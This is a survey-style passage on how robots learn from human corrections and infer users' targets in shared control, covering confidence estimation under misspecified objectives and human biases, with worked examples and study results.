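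*From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses no corrections during training. A person finds the steps where π0.5 tends to fail and writes a "contract" for each one, specifying where the step begins, which movements the robot may adjust and by how much, and what counts as success. AI coding agents turn each contract into programs that check the result, and a small add-on network practises the step while the original network stays fixed.

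After 29 minutes of practice, the robot's success over 20 attempts at moving a cable from one router to another rose from 50% to 95%. A two-armed robot's reported success at complete tasks rose from 32% to 61%. These latter figures are consistent with an average of two different measures. Success at putting earbuds in their case would have risen from 10% to 40%, and the share of LEGO bricks sorted in time rose from 54% to 82%. These tests also measure skill at a goal that someone had set beforehand.

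### Wrong lessons and lost skills

Suppose the mug happens to be red every time someone lowers it. A robot that learns weights for a fixed list of features can attribute the correction only to those features, which probably don't include colour. A pretrained policy receives the whole image, so "carry mugs low" and "carry red things low" fit the corrections equally well. The robot could learn either rule, and nobody would know which until someone used a blue mug. Langosco and colleagues' game-playing agent failed in a similar way when it kept its skills but no longer pursued the coin.

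A direct test would be to train the robot with one colour and then change it. Neither Welte and colleagues nor Zou and colleagues did this, but two other results are relevant. Su and colleagues always restarted earbud practice from nearly the same arrangement to save time. They think the add-on could learn adjustments that suited this arrangement but failed when the robot held the case at a different angle. Results improved when they trained new add-ons on a selection of past attempts that had a higher share of successes.

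FlowCorrect also had trouble distinguishing between situations. In the cube task, corrections for one position interfered with those for a nearby position that needed a different movement. The robot succeeded there in only 3 of 10 attempts. Corrections for pouring into a smaller cup raised success from 0 to 2 out of 10, while retraining the whole network on the same runs raised it to 10 out of 10.

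The evidence is clearer that corrections can damage a robot's other skills, since changing a parameter can affect behaviour in situations that nobody corrected. Welte and colleagues tested for this damage from 30 ordinary starting positions per task.

| Version | Average success at ordinary positions |
|---|---|
| Original network | 50% |
| Whole network retrained on corrected runs only | 37% |
| Whole network retrained on corrected runs and five uncorrected successes | 58% |
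| Add-on without the gate | 54% |
| Add-on with the gate | 65% |

The network retrained only on corrected runs succeeded in 91% of attempts at the difficult positions within the normal workspace. Someone who tested only the corrected failures would have thought it was the better network.

Su and colleagues saw similar damage when they ran a competing method that updates the whole network. The robot performed worse than it had with the original network and sometimes failed to unplug the cable, which it had done reliably before. They trained it with rewards for success instead of corrections and left out the human interventions that the method normally includes, so the result is evidence about the risk of changing a whole network, and only indirectly about corrections. Physical Intelligence and Meituan both limit this risk by starting each round of training from an earlier version of the network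 and using all the data collected so far.

Welte and colleagues' network learned each task from only eight demonstrations, so the amount of damage may differ in large models. A model with broader training might be harder to damage, but it has many more skills that engineers would need to retest after each correction.

### Whether a robot needs an explicit objective

The main argument for explicit objectives is that people can check them. After the first push in the mug example, an engineer could have read the weights, noticed the accidental preference for coming near the person and set it to 0. They could also have predicted how the arm would behave at the next table. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) makes the related argument that steering a pretrained policy requires a symbolic interpretation of what the person prefers,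 which the system then uses to change the network's actions.

The main argument against methods that learn weights for a list of features is that somebody has to choose the features. Height and tilt are easy to define, but Ai and colleagues give "the particular appearance of a cleanly folded t-shirt" as an example of something hard to express in language. It would be no easier to write as a formula, though a network can learn it from examples. Predicting how a weight generalises is also less useful if the person pushed the arm for a reason that isn't on the list. A network that receives the whole image isn't limited to a short list of reasons, but it allows too many explanations of a correction.

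The experiments don't settle this, partly because the two groups of researchers tested different things. Those who study weights usually told participants which preference to teach and measured whether the robot learned it. Those who study pretrained policies mostly corrected failures at an agreed task and compared different ways of training a network. They did not give the same corrections to a robot with explicit weights.

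The right choice may also depend on why the robot needs help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) distinguishes cases where the robot is confident, where the request is ambiguous and where the robot lacks the skill. The robot needs a clearer statement of the goal when the request is ambiguous, and a person can check that statement. If it lacks the skill, it needs more training, which doesn't require anyone to define features.

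Some pretrained systems already include statements that people can read, such as Su and colleagues' contracts and the step-by-step instructions from coaching. These let people inspect part of the goal, but an instruction is useful only if the network follows it. *Meituan-Robotics-0* describes a robot that could revert to familiar actions when given an unfamiliar instruction. In a simulated task that required aligning a box, it sometimes picked the box up instead.

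## Inferring which target a person is steering towards

A robot's objective can be much simpler than a set of weights or a large network. If the robot is unsure only about which object someone wants, it can list the objects and give each one a probability. Robots for people with limited movement often work this way, because many users can't push the robot's arm or hold its gripper and steer it with a joystick instead.

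Steering is slow because the gripper can move along three axes and rotate around three, but the joystick may have only two or three axes. The person therefore has to keep switching modes, for example from moving the gripper to turning it. Shared control, also known as shared autonomy, reduces this work by combining the person's commands with the robot's plan. The robot infers the target from the person's first few inputs and then helps move the arm there.

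### Updating a list of targets

Each joystick input changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new probability of a target ∝ old probability × P(input | the person wants that target)

*Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) uses the noisily rational model for the last term. In this model, the more directly an input moves the arm towards a target, the more likely a person who wants that target is to give that input.

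Suppose the list contains a mug and a bowl, and the person makes three inputs that are each twice as likely if they want the mug as if they want the bowl. The odds in favor of the mug go from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and then 8:1, so the probability that the person wants the mug rises from 1/2 to 8/9.

Now suppose the person wants a phone that lies to the left of the mug and isn't on the list. Each input has probability 0.3 if they want the phone, 0.2 if they want the mug and 0.1 if they want the bowl. The robot compares only the mug and the bowl, so it again reaches 8/9 for the mug. If the phone had been on the list and all three objects had started with equal probabilities, the same inputs would have given the phone 75% and the mug 22%. A probability of 8/9 therefore means only that wanting the mug explains the steering better than wanting the bowl.

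The calculation also treats every input as separate evidence. If the robot reads the joystick ten times a second, holding it in one position for a second would multiply the odds by 1,024, although the person made only one decision.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, look at the whole path so far instead. They ask how much of a detour it would be if the person were heading for each target:

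detour = cost of the path so far + lowest cost from here to the target − lowest cost from the start to the target

P(target | path) ∝ P(target) × exp(−detour)

Suppose a mug and a bowl are each 50 cm from the gripper's starting point, in different directions, and every 10 cm of travel counts as one unit. After moving 20 cm, the gripper is 32 cm from the mug and 45 cm from the bowl. This route is 2 cm longer than the straight path to the mug and 15 cm longer than the straight path to the bowl, so the detours are 0.2 and 1.5 units. If both targets were equally likely at the start, the probability that the person is steering towards the mug is now 79%.

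This works only if the robot's cost function ranks paths as the person would. Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that some people took direct routes while others moved along one dimension at a time, and that some went over obstacles while others went around them. Someone who moves forwards and then sideways will seem to be making a detour, even if that is the easiest way for them to use the joystick. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore suggest adapting the cost function to each user, using weighted features much like those of the mug-carrying arm.

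### Two ways to act on the probabilities

Once the robot has a likely target, it can blend its own command with the person's:

motion = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

The robot's share of control, α, ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, argue that α should depend partly on the robot's confidence. With two targets, a simple choice is α = 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the more likely target. If both targets are equally likely, the robot does nothing. If p = 8/9, the robot's command makes up 78% of the motion.

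The drawback is that the robot may withhold help it could already give. Suppose the mug and the bowl are both 50 cm ahead, with the mug 10 cm to the left and the bowl 10 cm to the right. While the person steers straight ahead, the odds stay even and α stays at zero, even though the arm has to move forwards to reach either object.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, avoid this by having the robot choose the action with the lowest expected cost over all the targets:

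expected cost = sum over targets of P(target) × cost of taking the action and then reaching that target optimally

If cost is distance, moving 30 cm straight ahead leaves the gripper 22.4 cm from both objects. Moving 30 cm towards the mug leaves it 21.0 cm from the mug and 26.0 cm from the bowl, an average of 23.5 cm. So at even odds the robot goes straight ahead, and it turns towards one object only as the evidence for that object grows. If the two objects were in opposite directions, moving towards one would mean moving equally far away from the other, so at even odds the robot would gain nothing by helping with either.

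In their user study, Javdani and colleagues found that people finished faster and with less input using their method than with blending. But ratings were mixed, because some people felt they had given up control in return for speed.

Expected-cost assistance also relies more heavily on the list of possible targets than blending does. If the person wants an unlisted object beside the gripper's starting position, the blending rule leaves them in control while the listed targets are equally likely. The expected-cost rule immediately starts moving the gripper away from the object, because every listed target lies ahead.

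### Motions that reveal the target

Expected-cost assistance uses the QMDP approximation, so the robot never moves just to learn more. Moving straight ahead is efficient, but it doesn't help the robot learn whether the person wants the mug or the bowl. Bajcsy and colleagues later used the same approximation for their robot arm.

In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, Gopinath and Argall (2020) present an algorithm that helps the robot infer the person's target sooner. It selects the joystick control mode in which the person's movements would best distinguish the targets. If the mug is on the left, the bowl is on the right, and both start out equally likely, a forward input might have probability 0.5 under either target, which leaves the odds at 1:1. In a sideways mode, a move to the left might have probability 0.8 if the person wants the mug and 0.2 if they want the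 bowl, so a single input would raise the mug's probability to 80%.

In a pilot study with eight people, this significantly reduced the number of button presses, and it helped more when the interface was more limited or the task more complex. The arm doesn't have to make exploratory movements, which might alarm someone sitting next to it. However, the method can only distinguish between objects on the list. If the person wants the phone on the far left, the sideways mode will make the robot confident about the mug sooner.

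People could also learn to steer more clearly. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest showing them the robot's current guess and how confident it is, so that they learn which inputs it interprets correctly. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people worked with a robot arm that conveyed its inferred target through visual or auditory feedback. The arm inferred the target the same way in every condition, so the study isolates the effect of how the arm presented its guess.

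### Faster help that people like less

Dragan and Srinivasa compared a timid version of blending, in which α stays small even when the robot is confident, with an aggressive one, in which α can be large even when the robot is unsure. People preferred aggressive help on hard tasks when the robot had the right target, and timid help when it had the wrong one. On easy tasks, some liked the small gain in speed from aggressive help, while others wanted to stay in control.

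Even correct help can make people feel less in control. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people steer a robot arm to a can of tomato paste at different values of α between 0 and 1. The robot already knew the target, so it couldn't guess wrong. As α rose, people's paths became shorter, but they agreed less with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

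Across 120 attempts, the correlation between path length and the sense of control was 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control when their paths were longer. α affects both, so the correlation doesn't show that longer paths make people feel more in control. The reported p-value is too small because each person contributed five attempts. Some attempts with a high α still got a rating above neutral, so the conflict between control and efficiency is not absolute.

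Collier and colleagues also let people set α themselves with a dial. In 54% of 192 attempts the average setting was about 0.5, in 20% it was about 1, and in 5% it was 0. People could turn the dial before or during an attempt, but in two thirds of attempts they didn't change it after starting. The dial always started at 0.5, which may partly explain why that setting was the most common. Still, few people wanted to do everything themselves, and most did not choose the setting that gave the shortest path.

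The participants came from a general pool of volunteers, and people who depend on such an arm may feel differently, but the evidence from disabled users is similar. Collier and colleagues cite two examples. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people with spinal cord injuries used either manual control or full automation for three weeks. Automation took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. In work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues on robot-assisted feeding, people tended to prefer versions that took more effort but left them more control.

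### How strong help hides a mistake

Most methods for inferring a target assume that people steer as they would without any help. Aronson and Short tested this assumption in a computer game in which 24 people used arrow keys to move a spiked ball and pop bubbles. Without help, 15 people described actively controlling the ball. When the computer chose all of the ball's movements and used the key presses only to infer which bubble the person wanted, four described actively controlling it. Ten described pressing keys more or less at random, and eight said they did very little.

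People popped the most bubbles in this last condition because any bubble counted as a success. A person who wants a particular object would not benefit in the same way, and no one could tell from the number of successes alone that the robot had stopped receiving useful evidence.

A wrong target makes the evidence even harder to interpret. Return to the person who wants the phone to the left of the mug. The robot gives the mug 8/9, so α is 0.78. Once the gripper is between the phone and the mug, the person steers left at full speed while the robot steers right at full speed:

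motion to the left = 0.22 × 1 − 0.78 × 1 = −0.56

The gripper moves right at more than half speed, although the person is steering left as hard as the joystick allows. The robot learns almost nothing from this resistance. Both listed objects are now on the right, so steering left is about equally improbable under either, and the odds barely change. A robot that used the gripper's path as evidence would do even worse, because it would become more confident that the person wants the mug as the gripper approached it, although the robot itself had caused that movement.

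Aronson and Short created a similar situation with a real robot arm in a public walkway. Thirty people tried to pick up one of two cups of sweets while the robot's assistance pulled the gripper towards three arbitrary points around the cups, so none of the robot's possible targets was correct. After four attempts, the researchers made the task easier for people who had done badly and harder for those who had done well.

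| Attempts | Person's share of the motion | Successful grasps | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four, all 30 people | 50% | 42 of 120 (35%) | 29.9 s |
| Next four, 16 people with no more than one success | 80%, at half the speed | 61 of 64 (95%) | 10.6 s |
| Next four, nine people with two successes | 50% | 16 of 36 (44%) | 14.9 s |
| Next four, five people with three or more successes | 20%, at 1.5 times the speed | 10 of 20 (50%) | 26.4 s |

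Everyone succeeded at least once, so people can overcome help aimed at the wrong target. The large improvement at the easier level suggests that weaker help does less damage when it is wrong, but the slower speed may also have contributed. No one attempted the task without assistance, so the study doesn't measure how much harder the wrong targets made it.

Some participants succeeded by finding positions where the arm would stay still despite the robot's pull. Others first moved the joystick just to see how the arm responded. In both cases the inputs were responses to the robot's behaviour, so a robot that interpreted them as movements towards a target would draw the wrong conclusion.

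The problem can continue after the task if the robot also learns from it. Dragan and Srinivasa warn that when a prediction is wrong, aggressive help corrupts the training data, because the recorded path includes the person's reaction to the mistake. They suggest discarding examples where the robot detects that its prediction failed. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), Zurek, Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot return control to the person when no target on its list explains their input.

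### Letting a vision model propose the targets

If the phone is missing from the list of possible targets, the robot could compile its own list. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds possible targets with a camera on the gripper and then blends commands as before. In three tabletop tasks, the system performed as well as one that knew the possible targets in advance, and using it took significantly less effort than steering without help. So finding objects may not be the main difficulty in simple tabletop scenes.

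Inferring what someone wants to do with an object is harder. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. The system first prompts the model to list plausible actions, such as picking up a jar or going to a door. It then gives the model recent images of the person's steering and prompts it to choose which of those actions the person intends. The system runs this second step several times in parallel and suggests an action only if enough of the answers match. The robot then waits for the person to accept or reject the suggestion with a key press.

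General knowledge can help a robot infer the target. In one case, the person was holding a jar of pasta and the gripper had moved closer to a box of sweetener than to a pan. Methods that relied on the gripper's movement inferred that the person wanted to pour the pasta into the box, while CASPER chose the pan.

Thirteen people used a mobile robot for three long tasks, such as fetching pasta from a shelf and pouring it into a container.

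| Method | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 76% | 256 s |
| Help based on the distance to each target | 40% | 248 s |
| Help based on Bayesian inference | 45% | 253 s |
| CASPER | 89% | 219 s |

The two simpler kinds of help led to far fewer successes than no help at all, which shows that acting on a poor guess can be worse than not helping. One participant said of the Bayesian version that "the inferred intent is always wrong" and worried that the robot might hit them. Both methods were designed for grasping and needed CASPER to identify which type of action the person wanted, so they might do better at the tasks they were made for.

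People also rated CASPER higher than manual control on every satisfaction question that applied to both, unlike the users in earlier studies who preferred to keep control. This may be because CASPER never took over without permission, or because manual control was so laborious in these tasks. All 13 participants were able-bodied. Some said the robot had understood them but couldn't carry out the action, so not all the failures were errors of inference.

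CASPER's list can still be incomplete. The second prompt includes the instruction "You should only choose from the list of task choices provided!", so if the first step misses the phone, the second cannot add it. Repeating the question doesn't solve this, because every answer comes from the same list and may be the mug each time. The first prompt also tells the model to leave out actions the robot has already performed, which could exclude the right answer if someone wants to pick up an object again. Every intention must consist of an action and an object, so the list has no entry for "carry the mug, but keep it low".

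#### Predictions without a list

Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *I See What You Want*, remove the list. Their model, VIM, uses a few images from the person's steering and a record of completed actions to describe the current action and its purpose in free text, for example "pick up the apple" and "put the apple on the plate". They trained and tested it on 6,600 recordings of robots at work.

They measured how similar in meaning each description was to the correct one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They also ranked the 539 purposes in the test set by similarity to the prediction and checked whether the correct one was in the top ten.

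| Model | Similarity to the correct purpose | Correct purpose in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.470 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.554 | 39% |
| VIM | 0.821 | 79% |

A similarity of 0.821 doesn't mean that VIM is right 82% of the time, because "put the apple on the plate" and "put the apple in the basket" share most of their words but would send the arm to different places. The top-ten test is also lenient, and VIM still failed it 21% of the time. When neither the action nor the purpose had appeared in training, its similarity for the purpose fell to 0.717.

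VIM also depended little on how the person was steering. When Jia and colleagues gave it only the images from the start of each action and the record of completed actions, its similarity for the purpose was 0.792. Including the subsequent movement added only 0.029. Much of its success therefore seems to come from predicting what people usually do in a given scene. This helps when someone wants the usual thing, but it could hinder a person who wants to put the apple somewhere unexpected.

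In a test with a real arm, a pretrained robot policy acted on VIM's predictions. Over five tasks with five attempts each, operators spent 34.6% less time steering with VIM than with GPT-4o and 39.8% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna. VIM took about 0.7 to 0.8 seconds per prediction, compared with 2 to 3.5 seconds for the others. However, the policy moved the arm more slowly than a skilled operator did, so less steering did not always shorten the task.

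An open-ended description can include an object that designers forgot to list. The model can still confidently describe the wrong purpose, though, and Jia and colleagues say that VIM has no calibrated measure of confidence. The robot also has to be able to do what the description says. They trained the policy on at least 100 demonstrations of each task, so VIM could describe many more purposes than the arm could fulfil.

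For now, the main protection is that the operator reads and approves VIM's description before the robot takes over. This catches a mistake before it can affect the person's steering, but interrupts the person each time. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the guessing by having the person say what they want at the start. A pretrained policy then does the reaching, and the system prompts the person to step in when the arm makes contact with objects, where such policies tend to fail. This reduced people's mental and physical workload compared with steering throughout, and the robot succeeded significantly more often than it did on its own.

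## When nothing the robot can represent explains the correction

When a person steers towards a phone that isn't on the robot's list, the robot has to attribute the steering to the mug or the bowl. A robot that learns from pushes has the same problem when the person cares about something its features don't include. Bobu and colleagues demonstrate this with an arm that carries a coffee mug at the wrong angle. The person turns the mug upright, but the robot can only learn a weight for distance from the table. Turning the mug also moves the arm up or down a little, and the ordinary update treats that movement as the intended correction.

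Suppose α is 1 and closeness to the table rises from 0.30 to 0.40 while the person straightens the mug. The weight on closeness rises by 0.10, although the person has no opinion about height. The robot still holds the mug at an angle, so the person turns it again. If they also lift the arm this time, the weight falls. In Bobu and colleagues' demonstration, the arm's path oscillated as the false preference changed. Updating only the feature the person meant to correct can't solve this, because the robot has no feature for the mug's angle.

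### Why a belief over objectives does not help

Keeping a probability for every objective doesn't help either, because Bayes' rule only compares the objectives the robot has. For example, a robot might start with two equally probable objectives, "low" and "high". If the person then turns the mug, which has a probability of 0.02 if they want it low and 0.01 if they want it high, the probability of "low" rises to 67%. It would also rise to 67% if those probabilities were 0.6 and 0.3, even though the robot would then have considered the turn much more likely.

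*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the robot should also infer β, the number that measures how reliably a person picks the better option, which designers usually fix in advance. The robot's estimate of β is its situational confidence. If the person's objective is on the robot's list, their pushes should look nearly optimal for it, and the estimate should be high. If it isn't, the pushes will look random under every objective on the list, and the estimate should be low.

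In the example, the robot can also consider that β might be zero. If β is zero and there are ten possible pushes, each push has a probability of 0.10 whatever the person wants. The table starts from four equally probable combinations.

| Combination | Probability of this push | Probability of the combination afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Low, high β | 0.02 | 8.7% |
| High, high β | 0.01 | 4.3% |
| Low, β of zero | 0.10 | 43.5% |
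| High, β of zero | 0.10 | 43.5% |

The probability of "low" is now 52% instead of 67%, so the push has hardly changed it. The probability that β is zero has risen to 87%, which is a warning that something is missing.

β has a clear meaning here only if the weights have a fixed overall size, because doubling every weight and halving β gives the same predictions. Bobu and colleagues therefore scale each set of weights to length 1. For full demonstrations, they calculate the probabilities on a grid of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and compare each demonstration with 1,500 sampled paths. The robot can do this after the task, but it is too slow during a push.

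### Measuring wasted effort

For corrections, Bobu and colleagues found a way to estimate β without knowing the weights. They assume that a person first decides how the features should change and then looks for the easiest push that will do it. All pushes that change the features in the same way score equally well under any objective the robot can represent. The objectives therefore cancel out, and only the effort is left:

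P(push | feature change) ∝ exp(−β × λ × |u|²)

Here |u| is the size of the push and λ sets how much people dislike effort. The robot searches for u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the features in the same way. It then uses Laplace's method to approximate the sum over alternative pushes. Leaving out terms that don't contain β, the log-probability of the actual push is

(k/2) × log β − β × λ × (|u|² − |u*|²)

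The number k is how many dimensions the push has. The first part favours a high β, and the second part counts against a high β if the person wasted effort. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best estimate:

β = k / (2λ × (|u|² − |u*|²))

With k = 3 and λ = 1, a push of size 5 gives a β of about 1.5 if the gentlest equivalent push has size 4.9, because the person wasted almost no effort. A push straight down towards the table could fit this case. If a push of size 1 would have been enough, β is about 0.06. The person could have twisted the wrist strongly and happened to lower the mug slightly.

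The formula makes gentle pushes look better explained than hard ones. If the person twists the mug with a tenth of the force, the two sizes are 0.5 and 0.1. The person has wasted the same share of their effort, but β rises a hundredfold, to 6.25. Each gentle push may do little damage, since it usually changes the features less, but many of them could still teach the robot something false.

### Scaling the update

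The size of β depends on λ, so the robot needs data on which values are normal. To collect it, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people each correct an arm's height, its distance from them or the angle of its cup. The arm recorded the pushes without learning from them. They then estimated β with different features removed from the robot's list, so that the remaining features could explain the same push well in one calculation and poorly in another.

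The estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot's list of features included the one the person meant. They were close to zero when that feature was missing, but varied widely when it was included because some people pushed more efficiently than others. A low β can therefore mean either that the feature is missing or that the person pushed inefficiently. When the feature was missing, the pushes also changed the remaining features enough to cause substantial unintended learning.

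The researchers fitted one curve to each group of estimates, separately for each feature. With these curves, the robot can turn a new β into q, the probability that its features can explain the correction. For example, if a β of 0.06 is nine times as common among poorly explained pushes, and both kinds of push are equally common, q is 10%. The update is then

new weights = old weights + α × q × (features of intended path − features of planned path)

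When the person turns the mug upright, the weight on closeness to the table now rises by 0.01 instead of 0.10. If q is 1, the update is the one Bajcsy and colleagues used, and if q is 0, the robot learns nothing.

In the full method, q also depends on how probable the feature change would be in each case. If the features can't explain the correction, the robot assumes that they changed at random, following a bell curve centred on its own plan. The designers have to choose the curve's width, and if they make it extremely wide or narrow, the robot goes back to learning from every push. Bobu and colleagues set the width using the recorded corrections and had no automatic way of choosing it.

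A robot that learns less from a push still carries the mug at an angle, so the method limits the harm but doesn't give the person what they want. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) suggests other responses to low confidence. The robot could stop and ask for clarification if a misunderstanding might be critical, or ignore the input if it is doing a familiar task and only accommodating preferences where possible.

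### The study of corrections

Bobu and colleagues then tested the method during a task with 12 people, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature that the person needed to correct. Each person worked with a robot that estimated β and with one that kept β fixed. The table compares the two robots.

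| Measure | Robot lacked the feature | Robot had the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower (p = 0.001) | No clear difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Total distance the weights moved while learning | Shorter (p = 0.0025) | No clear difference (p = 0.16) |

The method reduced false learning when a feature was missing, without detectably harming learning when none was missing. As in the first study of the learning arm, the p-values are probably too small, because the analysis seems to treat nearly all of the 192 recorded attempts as independent. The calibration data also came from the same kind of arm and included corrections to the same two features, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work in a new home with different objects.

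Participants noticed less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β. The paper reports p = 0.0046, but the F(1, 7) = 9.15 printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. Participants did not rate this robot as significantly better at completing the task (p = 0.35) or at understanding how they wanted it done (p = 0.46). This makes sense, because neither robot could learn the missing feature.

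### Missing features that resemble known ones

Bobu and colleagues found a more serious problem when they tested the method on full demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it moved a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot became highly confident in the right objective after 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, the robot had no feature for what they wanted, and its confidence in every objective was low. The method worked as intended in these two cases.

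The researchers then had people start from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body now also stayed well clear of the laptop, and the robot became confident that the person wanted to avoid it. High confidence shows only that some objective fits the behaviour. If the person later put the laptop away, the robot would have no reason to keep hot coffee away from them, and its earlier confidence would have given no warning of this.

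Other participants started from the same position but took a path that ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence stayed low. With all 12 demonstrations combined, avoiding the laptop was still the best explanation, but the robot was less confident in it than when people had really been avoiding the laptop. Varied demonstrations therefore help expose a false explanation. But a person who corrects a robot in one kitchen may not provide much variety, because the laptop may always be in the same place.

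The robot's confidence can also be too low when no feature is missing. Its table feature adds up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the best path drops to the table immediately and then moves along it. People lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural to them. A single demonstration didn't clearly identify the objective, but all 12 together did. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a person who wants something outside the hypothesis space from one who just behaves differently from the noisily rational model.

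Giving the robot more features makes it less likely to lack one it needs, but also makes a missing feature harder to detect. If the robot can represent only distance from the table, a twist of the wrist is clearly an inefficient way to change that distance. If it has 50 features, some combination of them will probably respond to the twist and seem to explain it. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem with expressive hypothesis spaces and think only more, and more varied, input can solve it. A pretrained policy would be an extreme case because it can respond to almost anything in an image.

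*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a different warning sign. The robot asks about features that vary widely between demonstrations. This can reveal a feature that people neglected to demonstrate, but only if the robot can already measure it.

### Returning control to the person

Zurek and colleagues apply situational confidence to shared control. They use the detour that Dragan and Srinivasa calculate for each target, which is how much longer the person's route is than the best one. With the simplest version of their estimate,

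β for a target = (time steps × dimensions of control) / (2 × detour)

The robot's share of the motion is 1 − 1/β for the most likely target, or zero if β is below 1. Dividing the detour by the number of time steps accounts for the extra chances people have to steer imperfectly on a longer route.

Suppose that after ten time steps of steering in three dimensions, the detour is 20 units if the person wants the mug and 25 if they want the bowl. If β is fixed at 1, the mug is about 148 times as probable as the bowl, so the robot gives the mug a probability of 99% and takes almost complete control under the simple blending rule. If the robot estimates β instead, it gets only 0.75 for the mug and 0.60 for the bowl, so the person keeps full control. Zurek and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulation. When someone steered perfectly towards an unlisted target, the probability of one listed target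 quickly rose to 1, while the robot's confidence in every target stayed low.

Eleven people then used a keyboard to steer a simulated arm, because the pandemic prevented tests on a real one. When the target was on the robot's list, the confidence-based method reduced their effort and error compared with steering alone, about as much as ordinary blending did. When the target was unlisted, or they wanted to pour from a cup at an unlisted place, they made less effort and smaller errors with this method than with blending. Their results were about the same as with no help, which is the best one could expect before the robot has learned the new task.

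Blending did produce smoother paths in the pouring task, but according to Zurek and colleagues, this was because the robot forced people towards the wrong target and kept them from pouring. Smooth motion can therefore be a misleading measure of good assistance.

They also warn that someone who steers very erratically towards a listed target may appear to want something new. A person with a tremor might then lose the robot's help even though their target is on the list, which could be a serious drawback in a device for people with limited movement.

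### Options the person never considered

Someone whose behaviour seems inefficient may also have had fewer options than the robot assumes. The robot's choice set, its list of everything the person could have done, is then wrong.

Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that contains lava and a goal square. The simulated person considers only routes that end at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests a place to finish. They demonstrate a long route that crosses lava, although a route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal would be better by their own standards. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several and assumes that the person also considered the better route, so it learns a badly wrong objective from the demonstration.

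If the person picks something that isn't in the robot's choice set, the robot can at least tell that its assumptions are wrong. Freedman and colleagues therefore studied cases where the choice is in both sets, and they proved that these errors can cancel out. Their theorem has two main conditions:

- The person would make the same choice from either set.
- Each possible pair of sets is as likely to occur the other way round, with the robot's set and the person's set swapped.

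The expected regret relative to a robot that knows the person's real options is then zero, because swapping the sets turns any loss into an equal gain.

The shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts doesn't meet the first condition, because they would have chosen differently if they had noticed both packets. In simulations of this kind of error, regret depended on how the robot's set of options overlapped with the person's. When the robot's set contained all the person's options plus a better one, the average regret was 0.23. When each set contained options that the other lacked, and the best option was only in the robot's, the average was 2.06. This second average comes from only 24 cases, and the worst case accounts for about half of their total regret.

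Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger choice set when in doubt. If the robot's set includes everything the person considered, the person's choice will usually be better than at least one alternative, and the robot is less likely to learn the exact opposite of what the person wants. But this works only if the person had at least two options. The shopper noticed only one packet, so a robot that assumes a larger set can still conclude that the shopper likes paying more for fewer peanuts.

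### Habits that look like preferences

People also make systematic mistakes when they know all their options. In a simulation in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far ahead for them to consider. A robot that uses the noisily rational model assumes that the person weighed up both rewards, and infers that the nearby one is worth almost as much. Similarly, if someone pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop only at the last moment, the robot might wrongly infer that they don't mind the arm coming close.

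Chan and colleagues simulated several such biases, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They found that using the noisily rational model for a biased person could be worse than not learning at all. They measured the robot's error by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the true objective. With 64 equally probable objectives, a robot that learns nothing has a log loss of 4.2. If it becomes sure of a wrong objective and gives the true one a probability of only 0.1%, its log loss rises to 6.9.

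The robot didn't need a perfect model of the person's bias, though. In many cases, it did much better than with the noisily rational model if it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better if it knew the person was short-sighted but was wrong about the form this took.

A bias can even be useful if the robot models it correctly. In a driving simulation, far-sighted drivers merged into a lane in much the same way whatever their preferred speed, so the robot could learn almost nothing about that preference from their behaviour. The most short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and their behaviour provided about half the information needed to identify the preference. All of these drivers were simulated because researchers can't observe a real person's true objective or choose their biases.

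Another approach is to reduce β for feedback that is likely to be biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) tests this on reward models, which learn from human feedback to score language models' answers. For each question, the training data contained three biased responses and one unbiased one. Accuracy with this method was 67.6% on one dataset and 49.2% on another, compared with about 2% and 10% when β was fixed or random. Like situational confidence, this method gives less weight to misleading input but doesn't model the bias behind it.

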